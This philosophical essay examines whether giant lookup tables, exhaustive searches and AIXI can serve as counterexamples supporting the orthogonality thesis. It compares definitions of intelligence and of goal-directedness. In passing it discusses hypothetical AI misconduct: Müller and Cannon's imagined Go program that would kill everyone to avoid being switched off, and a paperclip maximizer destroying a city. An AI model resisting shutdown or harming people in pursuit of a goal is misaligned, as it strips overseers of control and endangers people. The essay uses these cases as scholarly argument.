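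The measure needs another adjustment before it can support orthogonality. It adds up rewards, so an agent that makes paperclips in a world that rewards winning at chess scores poorly, however well it plans. To score agents with arbitrary goals, the measure has to replace the reward with each agent's own utility function. Each goal then has its own scale, so saying that two agents with different goals are equally intelligent also requires a rule for comparing scales. One candidate is to compare the percentage of the best achievable score that each agent reaches.

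Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of their definition of intelligence, and call including them "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable fact about the universe, the definition does not need to mention them. If the limits turned out not to be fundamental and someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, they think it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

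The rat is a good argument against defining intelligence as output divided by brain size, but a definition could instead require some minimum efficiency, which both the rat and the human would meet. The claim that resource limits are unnecessary does not apply to the orthogonality thesis. That thesis covers every logically possible agent, so the limits of the actual universe exclude none of them, and a definition that ignores resources would still count the giant tables as intelligent.

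### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky proposed a definition of intelligence that does count resources. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he counts the possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. For an agent that always gets three paperclips from the lever machine, the result is one in eight, since random pulls would do so one time in eight. The agent has therefore shown three bits of optimization power, because $2^3 = 8$. The post defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and Yudkowsky suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted this definition in 2012.

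A longer version of the lever game shows how much the division changes the result. Suppose the lamp has ten colors, there are 100 pulls, and each color determines which way to pull for a paperclip. Random pulls would produce all 100 paperclips with probability $2^{-100}$, so an agent that never misses shows 100 bits of optimization. A lookup table needs about $10^{99}$ entries to do this, so it achieves about $10^{-97}$ bits per entry. A person who knows how the machine works needs only eleven short instructions, one for the first pull and one for each color, and achieves about nine bits per instruction. An exhaustive search needs little memory, but it has to consider about $10^{129}$ possible sequences of events. AIXI would need infinite computation, so its ratio is zero.

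These results depend on which resources count. The table performs only 100 lookups during the game, one for each bit, so it would look very efficient if the definition counted only computation during use. To avoid this, the definition has to count storage, and perhaps also the work of filling in the entries. Yudkowsky notes a similar ambiguity about Deep Blue, whose programmers built it once but which has to compute every game separately. It is also unclear how to weigh a stored entry against a step of computation, and so whether the table or the search ranks lower. Both use so many resources that any sensible weighting would rank them far below the person.

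Block would regard this kind of definition as a concession. He discusses a proposal that sensible replies are a sign of intelligence only if the machine avoids an exponential explosion, in which each additional step of a task multiplies the work. This is a condition on inner processing, so anyone who accepts it has accepted psychologism. He also finds it ambiguous whether the machine must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it. The first reading might exclude humans, because our brains may merely postpone the explosion for long enough, and the second might admit some ingenious variant of his machine. A ratio avoids this ambiguity because it yields degrees of efficiency instead of a yes or no, but it leaves open how much efficiency the orthogonality thesis should demand.

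### Skill at new tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. If an engineer writes a chatbot by specifying an answer to every query, he considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Developers can also give a system skill by supplying more data. Given enough recorded examples, a hashtable that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one could master any video game and still fail at anything very different from those examples.

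The orthogonality table is an extreme case of skill supplied in advance, since all of its competence is in place before its first action. Even the table that copies AIXI would only appear to learn from experience, because its entries already contain the results of everything it could learn. An exhaustive search is more flexible, since one program works for many tasks, but somebody has to give it a complete description of each task because it never learns one for itself.

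AIXI probably does very well by this standard, since it starts with almost no prior knowledge. Legg and Hutter note that their measure, on which AIXI comes first, favors agents that learn quickly from data. This assumes that computing time doesn't count. Chollet states his definition in terms of knowledge and experience, but he designed his ARC puzzles, which put it into practice, to resist brute force as well as memorization. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of these benchmarks, reports that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. However, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that strict tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

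| | Reward across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Optimization per resource (Yudkowsky) | Skill per prior knowledge and experience (Chollet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | From very low to almost the maximum, depending on its entries | Extremely low, if storage counts | Extremely low |
| Exhaustive search | The same as a table with the same policy | Extremely low | Low |
| AIXI | The maximum | Zero | Probably high, if computing time is free |
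| Human | Unknown | High | High |

### Why search is the harder case for the critic

Exhaustive search compares the consequences of policies, which is literally prediction and means-ends reasoning. Block's objection to stored conversations therefore does not apply to it.

Block also sketches a machine that is closer to an exhaustive search. It imitates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in that person's body. He thinks it is "arguably" unintelligent, though he admits that his argument is incomplete. When the person does philosophy, the machine behaves the same way, but it is only calculating trajectories. An exhaustive search might also calculate trajectories, but it does so to compare the consequences of its own possible actions, and then it acts on the comparison. That makes it a planner rather than an imitation of one, because a planner compares plans and acts on the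 best one.

The critic's better objection is about efficiency. Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition of intelligence as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in a search space that appears immense. An exhaustive search goes through the entire space, and in the ten-color lever game each additional pull multiplies its work by 20.

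But the same program seems sensible on the original lever machine, where it has only 32 courses of events to check. It reasons the same way in the longer game, so critics who call it unintelligent there have to explain why the amount of computation should matter so much. Their best explanation is that any practical planner needs shortcuts, such as rules of thumb about which possibilities to ignore, and these might work better for some goals than for others. An exhaustive search ignores nothing, so its success with every goal is not evidence about planners that have to ignore some possibilities.

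### Armstrong's two standards

Armstrong's paper uses both kinds of standard. He writes that a better term for intelligence would be efficiency, the ability to solve problems effectively "given limited knowledge and resources", and says he will use "intelligent agent" and "efficient agent" as synonyms. Yet his first examples of highly intelligent agents, AIXI and its relatives and the computer outside the universe, are not at all efficient.

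Armstrong takes the phrase about limited resources from the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter quote this definition in their survey, and it is among those they criticize for including resource limits. Armstrong thus combines a definition from one side of this dispute with an example, AIXI, from the other. AIXI would not be intelligent by Wang's definition, because it never runs short of computing power.

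Armstrong's remark that an agent's inner process is irrelevant is a good answer to Block, but it does not remove the tension, because an agent's inner process is different from its use of resources. Two programs can sort a list by different methods in the same time and with the same memory. An observer who knows nothing about a program's method can still measure its running time and electricity use. Someone can therefore be indifferent to inner processes and still insist on efficiency, as Armstrong's wording suggests he should.

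The inconsistency affects only the opening of his argument, because the claim he goes on to defend is about efficient agents. But what he says about the extreme theoretical case holds only if he drops the limit on resources from his definition.

### What each definition costs a defender

Legg and Hutter's measure is the only one of the three under which both tables and searches can count as highly intelligent. A defender who adopts it has to choose the table for its performance across many environments and score each agent by how well it achieves its own goal. Adopting the measure also doesn't address the critic's complaint about agents that can't be built.

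Under Yudkowsky's definition, tables, exhaustive searches and AIXI are not intelligent, so the thesis needs a new proof about efficient agents. Chollet's definition excludes the table and probably the search, but a defender of the thesis might still argue from AIXI. That argument would cover only goals about the agent's own inputs and actions, because AIXI is restricted to those, unless someone could show that an agent with other goals learns equally well.

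Bostrom's own definition may suit a defender best. It excludes the table, because the table does no planning, but it sets no explicit limit on resources, so it arguably counts the exhaustive search as intelligent. The defender loses little by giving up the table, since the search also works equally well with any utility function. But the defender must then accept that a program that needs $10^{129}$ steps to play the ten-color lever game is at least as good a planner as a child who plays it perfectly with eleven instructions.

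## Whether a table has a final goal

The orthogonality thesis pairs intelligence with a final goal, so a table needs both to serve as an example. The entries of a paperclip table are "left" and "right", with no mention of paperclips. Every policy maximizes some utility function, so a defender can't show that the table has a final goal by pointing out that it maximizes one.

### A utility function for every policy

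Take any policy $\pi$, however pointless. Let $h$ be a complete history, meaning every action and observation from start to finish, and define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ gives} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ scores 1 whatever it observes, and no policy can score more, so $\pi$ is optimal. This holds in any environment and for any policy, even one chosen by tossing coins. In Grace's (2021) example, a creature that just twitches on the ground maximizes a function that returns 1 for whatever it does. A rock likewise maximizes the function that returns 1 for staying put. If staying put is its only possible action, it also maximizes every other utility function. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a "cheese-craving stone" for which random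 and optimal behavior are the same because it can't move.

Armstrong similarly remarks in his draft that one can always see an agent that makes finitely many decisions as maximizing some utility function. He adds that many duty-based moralities are equivalent to a function that gives 1 if the agent always decides correctly and 0 otherwise, which is $U_\pi$ with the correct decisions as $\pi$. The corresponding passage of the published paper omits both remarks. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) rely on a related existence proof in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They argue that if any histories of behavior avoid a list of safety problems, then there is a reward function whose optimal policies all avoid them too.

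If maximizing some utility function were enough for having a goal, the proof's second premise would hold automatically, but the thesis would lose most of its content because every agent would pursue its own goal perfectly. A table that averages one and a half paperclips on the lever machine would perfectly maximize a utility function that rewards its exact sequence of pulls, and there would be no incompetent agents for the thesis to cover.

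The AI researcher Rohin Shah used the same observation against a different argument, that advanced AI systems must be goal-directed because they will maximize expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his reasoning as follows: any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this reasoning as technically sound but argues that Shah overlooks another connection between utility maximization and goal-directedness.

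Even if we allow only utility functions about outcomes, such as the number of paperclips in the box, each of the 128 tables is optimal for some goal. A table that starts by pulling right can never make three paperclips, so it is optimal for the goal of having any number except three. A table that starts by pulling left always makes at least one, so it is optimal for the goal of having at least one. But if a goal has to rank the four possible numbers of paperclips without ties, only 12 of the 128 tables are optimal for any such goal. Whether it is informative to say that a table maximizes something therefore depends on how strictly we limit what counts as a goal.

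### One table, several goals

The reverse problem is that one table can be optimal for several goals. Here are three utility functions for the lever machine.

| Paperclips in the box | As many as possible | All three, or it doesn't count | All three, or else as few as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

All three functions assign their highest value to three paperclips, and only one seven-entry table guarantees three, so that table is the single best one for all three goals. The four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, and the same table is best for six of them.

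The entries also don't show whether a goal is final or only a means to another goal, which matters because the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. If someone will pay a dollar for each paperclip tomorrow, an agent that wants only dollars will pull the lever just as an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake would.

A larger table makes the ambiguity worse. Suppose a screen shows A or B before the first pull. After A, the table uses the seven entries that make the most paperclips with the original wiring, and after B, the seven that make the fewest. The same 14 entries could be used in two different worlds. In one, B indicates that someone has rewired the lever to swap left and right, so the table makes three paperclips every time and looks like a paperclip maximizer. In the other, the wiring never changes and B is an instruction to make as few paperclips as possible, so the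 table makes three after A and none after B, and looks like an obedient servant.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue more generally that the environment partly defines an agent's goal. Their example is a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. The obedient version of the table also fits this definition, which allows the policy to be just a list.

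### Behavior, history and internal structure

Since the entries alone don't determine a goal, a defender needs some other reason to say the table has one. The main candidates are what the table does, how it came about, and what is inside it.

Armstrong defines goals by behavior. In a footnote to the published paper, he counts an agent as having goals if it reaches "similar outcomes from very different starting positions". For example, an agent that makes ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. He calls this definition somewhat informal, and it is broad enough to include a marble that ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. This is not much of a problem for him, because he requires intelligence separately.

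The seven-entry table passes this test on a small scale, since it makes three paperclips whichever lamps light up. It would make none with a rewired lever, which a critic might count against it, but a search without information about the rewiring would also make none. If a screen shows whether the lever has been rewired, the 14-entry table succeeds on both machines. This reply, the defender's best, works for any finite set of circumstances that the observations reveal, because a complete table has an entry for each. No test of behavior alone can distinguish a search from a table with the same policy, so anyone who attributes goals on the basis of behavior has to attribute them to the table too.

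*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from Kenton and colleagues that seems stricter. A system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its decisions had different effects on the world. The small table fails because its seven entries never change, whereas the search that filled it in would have produced different entries for a different lever. The larger table is a borderline case. It switches columns when the screen shows B, which could equally be described as adapting or as following a single fixed policy. If adapting means computing a new policy, the definition no longer depends on behavior alone.

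How the table was made gives a more definite answer. If a program compiled the table by counting paperclips, the table is for making paperclips, even though other goals would have led to the same entries. Yudkowsky reasons similarly about consciousness in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), where he asks where a giant lookup table that talks like a human came from. He compares a table computed from a description of a human brain to a cellphone, which can talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person on the other end. If someone picked the table out of an enormous bin of tables, he locates the consciousness in whatever did the picking. If it came out of the bin by pure chance, he thinks it would not be conscious.

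Applied to goals, this implies that two physically identical tables could have different goals because different programs compiled them, and that a third that formed by accident would have none. This is awkward for the defender because the orthogonality proof shows only that the best table is one of the possible tables, not that anyone compiled it. The defender can add a compiler to the story, since one is logically possible, but in Yudkowsky's comparison the table only relays what comes from somewhere else. The compiler, which is an exhaustive search, would then be the better example of an agent with a goal.

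On the strictest view, which is based on internal structure, an agent has a goal only if it contains a representation of the goal that guides its choices. A search meets this condition because it ranks policies by a utility function, and replacing the function changes its choices. The table does not meet it, because the only things in it that could be replaced are the actions themselves.

But the condition may be too strict. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice represented their progress through a task, and conclude that mice can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. A rule that excludes the table because it doesn't represent paperclips might therefore exclude the mice too. The rule could instead require only an internal state that tracks progress. The table would still fail, unless its current position in the list counts as such a state.

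### Attempts to measure goals

Several researchers have tried to make the behavioral criterion for having a goal precise enough to exclude twitching creatures and rocks. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behavior, one treating it as a device that maps inputs to outputs and the other as an agent that pursues a goal more or less competently. An observer starts with equal odds on the two explanations and updates them by Bayes' theorem according to how well each predicts the system's actions.

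They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. The agent explanation had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device explanation was itself a small lookup table, with an action for each of 24 combinations of the cell ahead and the last move. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favored the device explanation by more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favored the agent explanation by about 940 to one. The odds also favored the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

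A giant table is a device by construction, but this test depends only on behavior, so it could still classify the table as an agent. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. The network merely reacts to positions, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. The test would classify a table that played perfect go the same way. The lever table is closer to their example of a thermostat, where "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The agent explanation adds little for the twitching creature, since writing its policy into a utility function takes at least as long as writing down the policy.

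The preference for short descriptions does not solve the whole problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. It shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the same policy. In any reasonable programming language, such degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives another pair that fits the policy and has similar complexity. A competent planner with a reward for paperclips therefore fits the lever table about as well as a perfectly incompetent planner with a penalty for them.

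Testing the table on more machines can rule out some goals. On a machine with only two paperclips left, a competent agent would make two if it wanted as many as possible, and none if it wanted three or, failing that, as few as possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioral experiments can in principle identify a goal under strong assumptions, including that the agent maximizes utility perfectly and that the observer can design the environments. But the incompetent paperclip hater would behave like the competent paperclip lover on every machine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rationality that do not come from observation. Knowing that a competent search compiled the table would supply those assumptions, but identifying the table's goal would then depend on its history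 again.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score that depends on how demanding a goal is. For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random policy that reaches that level. They then take the one that best predicts the system's actions and measure how much better it predicts them than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse that can go left or right scores one bit if it always goes toward the cheese, and about 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time.

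Each table on the lever machine specifies three choices between two actions, so the maximum score is three bits.

| Table | Goal | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes three paperclips | As many as possible | 3 |
| Always makes three paperclips | All three, or it doesn't count | 3 |
| Always makes two paperclips | Exactly two | 1.4 |
| Starts by pulling right | Any number except three | 0.2 |
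| Always makes no paperclips | As many as possible | 3 |

Every table that starts by pulling right is optimal for the goal of having any number except three, but that goal now scores almost zero because seven of the eight possible sequences of successes and failures satisfy it. The first two rows show that the score does not determine which goal the table has. The last row looks odd because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, their measure treats a policy that does as badly as possible as just as goal-directed as one that does as well as possible. They suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who finds this unintuitive.

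The trivial utility function returns if the goal can be about the agent's own actions, since every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals only over other variables, such as the contents of the box. The observer chooses these variables. The score depends only on the policy and the environment, so a table gets the same score as a search that makes the same choices.

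More recent proposals give different results for the table, mainly because some of them examine a system's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates an agent's capabilities and then checks whether it uses them for the task. The best paperclip table would do well, since it makes as many paperclips as it can. They also describe a 2024 method by Xu and Rivera that trains a classifier to detect goal-directedness from a neural network's internal activations. A table has no activations, so this method gives no result. The Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026, grades a system's behavior on several dimensions, including purpose. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the lowest level on the test's purpose scale is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive", which describes a table exactly. But the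 test assesses purpose by how consistently a system acts and how well it resists redirection, and a table with suitable entries could do well on both.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such method measures an objective property. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. To test whether goals can be detected inside networks, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, since the tasks were artificial and, as they acknowledge, the classifiers may have been unsuitable. But if they are right that goals depend on the observer's model, there is no single answer to whether the table or the search has a goal.

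### How strict the standard has to be

A defender of the lookup-table proof therefore has to choose what counts as having a goal. If maximizing any utility function is enough, that definition makes the thesis as trivial as defining intelligence as getting the best results does. If a goal has to be an internal representation that guides choice, the table has no goal, and the proof doesn't show that a table can combine intelligence with even one goal.

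A demanding behavioral standard, such as a high score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for some outcome in the world, is a reasonable compromise. It excludes rocks and includes the best paperclip table. Under this standard, the proof shows that many outcomes can be goals, because for each one there is a policy that brings it about too reliably for chance to be a good explanation. That is enough for someone worried about what a machine will do, since a table that turned a city into paperclips would be just as destructive without desires. The proof is less useful against philosophers who argue that any agent with purposes must, on reflection, respect the purposes of others, because they can reply that the table has no purposes to reflect on.

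The exhaustive search is a better example for the defender than the table, as it was for intelligence, because it meets both the structural and behavioral standards for having a goal. But its goal is a separate input, so it is the easy case that Armstrong set aside.

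## The reply that one possible counterexample is enough

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can grant that nobody will ever build these agents and reply that this does not matter. The thesis contradicts the inevitability claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent ends up with a particular goal or morality. A single exception makes that claim false, however large or slow the agent is.

Mathematicians accept counterexamples of this kind. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that at least half of the whole numbers up to any limit above 1 have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that this fails for some limit, which he estimated at about $10^{361}$. The conjecture covered every limit, so his proof showed it was false, even though nobody could ever count that far.

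Arbital uses the same reasoning. Researchers can write down formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and pursue any given goal, and these agents are counterexamples to any argument about what all possible minds must do. One such argument is that an AI system built to make paperclips would reflect on this goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life.

The simplest formulas do not quite refute that argument, because the agents they describe cannot modify themselves. Someone could still hold that every agent able to rewrite its goals ends up with the same ones. In reply, Arbital cites research on "tiling agents", which can design their successors without losing their original goals. As of early 2017, the latest designs needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. If the time were $2^{2^n}$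 steps, a statement of size 10 would take about $10^{308}$ steps. These designs work with any utility function, so they are counterexamples to the claim about all self-modifying agents, though they are no easier to build than the giant tables.

### Who believes in inevitability

The reply would be pointless if nobody held the claim it refutes. In *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong pointed out that if every superintelligence converges on the true morality, its creators cannot prevent this. In the comments, Wei Dai quoted Bostrom's footnote about logical possibility and asked, "But then who are they arguing against?" He wondered whether any AI researcher thought that even a builder with unlimited intelligence and computing power could not create an AI with arbitrary goals, and he noted that Pei Wang did not think this.

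Lookup tables are not evidence against Wei Dai's own doubt, which was about practice. He suggested that the only workable routes to superintelligence, such as artificial evolution or letting digital copies of very clever people improve themselves, might severely restrict the goals it can have.

Another commenter, thomblake, thought the inevitability claim was common among moral realists, who believe there are objective moral facts. He gave their argument roughly as follows.

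1. Morality is what one ought to do, so anyone who is right about morality and has no weakness of will does the moral thing.
2. A superintelligence will be better than people at learning facts, including moral ones.
3. It may also be better at avoiding weakness of will.
4. It will therefore behave more morally than people do, and eventually converge on the true morality.

Armstrong said he knew quite a few philosophers who believed in such convergence and also thought people could control a superintelligence, but he declined to name them.

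In his published paper, Armstrong does name some opponents, and he calls the argument that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally "a surprisingly common one". One of these opponents is Kornai, who takes his argument about agents' rights from Alan Gewirth's book *Reason and Morality* (1978). According to Gewirth, an agent that acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good. It must therefore regard its freedom and well-being as good too, since it needs them to act, and claim a right to them. Because it claims this right simply as an agent, it must grant the same right to all other agents to be consistent. If the argument works, it shows what a consistent agent has to accept. It doesn't show that every capable agent will behave accordingly, and one capable agent that behaved otherwise would be enough to prove that they don't all do so.

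Armstrong also cites Waser, who argued in 2008 that any AI system that starts with some mild constraints will tend toward certain moralities. A paperclip table that violates those constraints from the beginning is not a counterexample, because the claim covers only systems that start with them.

So the thesis did have opponents, but perhaps not many among AI researchers. According to Arbital's article, nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments is known to think that sufficiently capable AI systems automatically adopt human-friendly goals. Christiano complained in a comment on the article that inevitability was the only alternative to orthogonality it mentioned. He thought philosophers might take this alternative seriously but it was not really plausible. The view may be more common among people who have never argued about it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and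 Everett describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI system would also be more moral.

### Critics who do not claim inevitability

More recent critics connect intelligence with moral insight but make weaker claims, which a single exception may not refute. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They object to an argument for AI risk that combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this premise is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and is invalid.

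Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. The argument for risk requires the program to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. It also requires that the program never realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first two realizations but not the third. They doubt that any notion of intelligence general enough to make a system this dangerous excludes ethical reflection on goals.

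An exhaustive search with a complete model of the world answers this doubt well. It works out every consequence of every policy, so it would find that being turned off prevents a win. But it uses consequences only to calculate the chance of winning, so it would never evaluate whether winning matters. The line is not arbitrary here, because it separates questions that affect this calculation from those that do not. Müller and Cannon could reply that the search succeeds only because it is exhaustive. They emphasize that a general intelligence has to recognize what is relevant as its situation changes, and a practical system that can do this might also be able to question its goals.

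They also argue that because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, defenders need substantial new arguments to deny that a superintelligence could do the same. But this is an existence argument too. It shows that some intelligent agents revise their goals on reflection, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the standard argument for risk survives their criticism.

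The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, is closer to the moral realists in Armstrong's discussion. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if there are moral facts, a vastly intelligent agent would discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and a fully rational agent would then pursue pleasure. But the post's conclusion is modest. Bentham's Bulldog thinks moral realism is about 85% likely to be true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%, and still puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8%.

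The post also answers the counterexample by arguing that we can imagine a being that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, but we should still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. Bentham's Bulldog is concerned with whether an agent that people design to be far more intelligent than any human would recognize its goal as misguided while becoming that intelligent. A table that never goes through such a process doesn't show whether this would happen.

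### Whether the counterexample understands morality

The realists' argument depends on two premises, that every sufficiently intelligent agent understands morality and that anyone who understands morality is moved by it. A realist who believes both can accept that the paperclip table exists and deny, as Block would, that it understands anything. On this view, the table is not a counterexample to the second premise, because it does not understand morality. It is a counterexample to the first premise only if it is intelligent, which the realist does not have to grant. The table refutes only the behavioral claim that nothing could be supremely effective at serving an immoral goal.

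Bostrom allows for counterexamples of this sort. He suggests that a system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires, and that it could still pursue any goal. The table fits this description well. But an opponent whose theory is about how moral beliefs affect desires can reply that the theory does not apply to such a system.

The exhaustive search is harder to dismiss. To count future paperclips in a world with people, it has to predict what those people will do. If a speech about workers' rights would start a strike at a paperclip factory, the search has to predict the speech, the audience's reaction and the strike. It could therefore predict every judgment any moral philosopher would ever make, but would use these predictions only to make more paperclips.

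Whether the search understands morality depends on what understanding requires. An anthropologist can predict which foods a community will refuse as unclean without being reluctant to eat them. If predicting moral judgments is enough, the search understands morality and is not moved by it, so the premise about motivation is false. If understanding morality requires being moved by it, that premise is true by definition. But then the search plans perfectly without understanding morality, so if the search is intelligent, the premise about understanding is false.

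A realist might object that a model of every physical event could still leave out the moral facts. If those facts don't affect events, the search predicts just as well without them. If they do, perhaps because people perceive them and act on them, a complete model includes their effects, and the search takes those effects into account.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because, as Bostrom points out, an agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override the motivation that comes with a moral belief. An agent could be somewhat motivated to spare a forest but more strongly motivated to clear it to make paperclips.

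The common form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgment brings motivation with it, is weaker than the realists' argument needs. It says only that people who sincerely judge an act right are at least somewhat motivated to do it, so an agent that makes no moral judgments is consistent with it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, likewise argues that the case against orthogonality from moral realism and internalism misunderstands what internalism implies. He also rejects an argument that moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other, which he says misconstrues the claim that intelligence and goals are independent.

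### Power under another name

An opponent can still insist that real intelligence includes reasonable ends, or at least the ability to reconsider one's ends, and that the search is therefore not intelligent. Arbital replies that this only changes the vocabulary. If an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy, refusing to call it intelligent would not make it less powerful or change what it does with the energy. Bostrom similarly warns against overlooking systems that fail some normative standard of rationality but can still strongly influence the world.

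This is a good reply about any powerful system that could exist. Müller and Cannon partly agree, since they think that merely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. But the reply does not help someone defending the lookup table. A table too big for the universe cannot build Dyson spheres, and neither can a search that would take longer than the lifetime of every star, so nobody needs to worry about their power, whatever we call them.

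The counterexample reply and the reply about power are therefore hard to combine. A defender may use an agent that could never exist to refute a claim about all possible minds, but then it matters whether that agent really has a mind. The defender can set that question aside by talking only about effects, but this requires an agent that could actually affect the world.

### The burden of proof

Some defenders rely on a presumption instead of an example. They say we should treat a system's intelligence as uninformative about its goals until someone gives a specific reason to think otherwise. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a related argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles says we have no reason to expect to "hit the target" without a specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny part of an enormous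 space of goals.

Critics, including Goertzel, reply that AI systems are made by people, not drawn at random. Suppose there are a million possible goals and ten of them are safe. A random draw is safe one time in 100,000. If developers aim for the ten safe goals, succeed nine times out of ten, and otherwise get a goal at random, the result is safe about 90% of the time. The possible goals and the counterexamples to inevitability are the same in both cases. Both the random draw and the developers' success rate are assumptions.

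The two sides may also mean different things by "reveals". Children with larger feet read better on average because they are older, so shoe size is evidence of reading ability even though it doesn't cause it. Intelligence could be evidence about goals in the same way, if the only people able to build a superintelligence also tend to give their systems certain goals. Defenders are right to ask for an argument before accepting that intelligence itself produces good goals, but that doesn't entitle them to conclude that intelligence and goals are unrelated among the systems people build.

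Armstrong's draft gives a more careful version, called the "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis". He writes that, as far as anyone knows now, if people could build superintelligent systems at all, they could build them with more or less any goals. He expects this thesis to narrow as researchers learn how such systems will work. He thinks it will probably have "pretty much collapsed" just before the first one is built, because the likely result will be either a system with the goals its designers want or one that reflects particular mistakes. In this version, the presumption reflects what people do not yet know, and evidence can overturn it.

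When the commenter on his draft suggested that philosophical ability might lead all advanced agents to the same goal, Armstrong admitted that nobody knows enough about philosophy to rule this out, but added that nobody knows enough to call it likely either. This is a reason for uncertainty, but it does not by itself support his view that such convergence is very unlikely.

### From "not all" to "likely"

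The inevitability claim and the orthogonality thesis are not exact opposites. Let $I(x)$ mean that $x$ is a highly intelligent possible agent, $M(x)$ that $x$ has moral goals, and $H(x,g)$ that $x$ has the final goal $g$, where $g$ ranges over the goals the thesis covers.

- Inevitability: $\forall x\,(I(x) \rightarrow M(x))$
- Its negation: $\exists x\,(I(x) \wedge \neg M(x))$
- Orthogonality: $\forall g\,\exists x\,(I(x) \wedge H(x,g))$

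One possible intelligent paperclip maximizer is enough to refute inevitability, but orthogonality requires a possible intelligent agent for each goal. If paperclips and human happiness were the only goals an intelligent agent could have, inevitability and orthogonality would both be false. The table proof and the search do cover each goal, but a defender who replies that one counterexample is enough is defending a weaker claim than Bostrom's.

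None of the three formulas contains a probability. Pólya's conjecture is false, but it holds for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256, so someone who tests it on limits of ordinary size will never see it fail. Similarly, immoral superintelligences could be possible without people ever building one.

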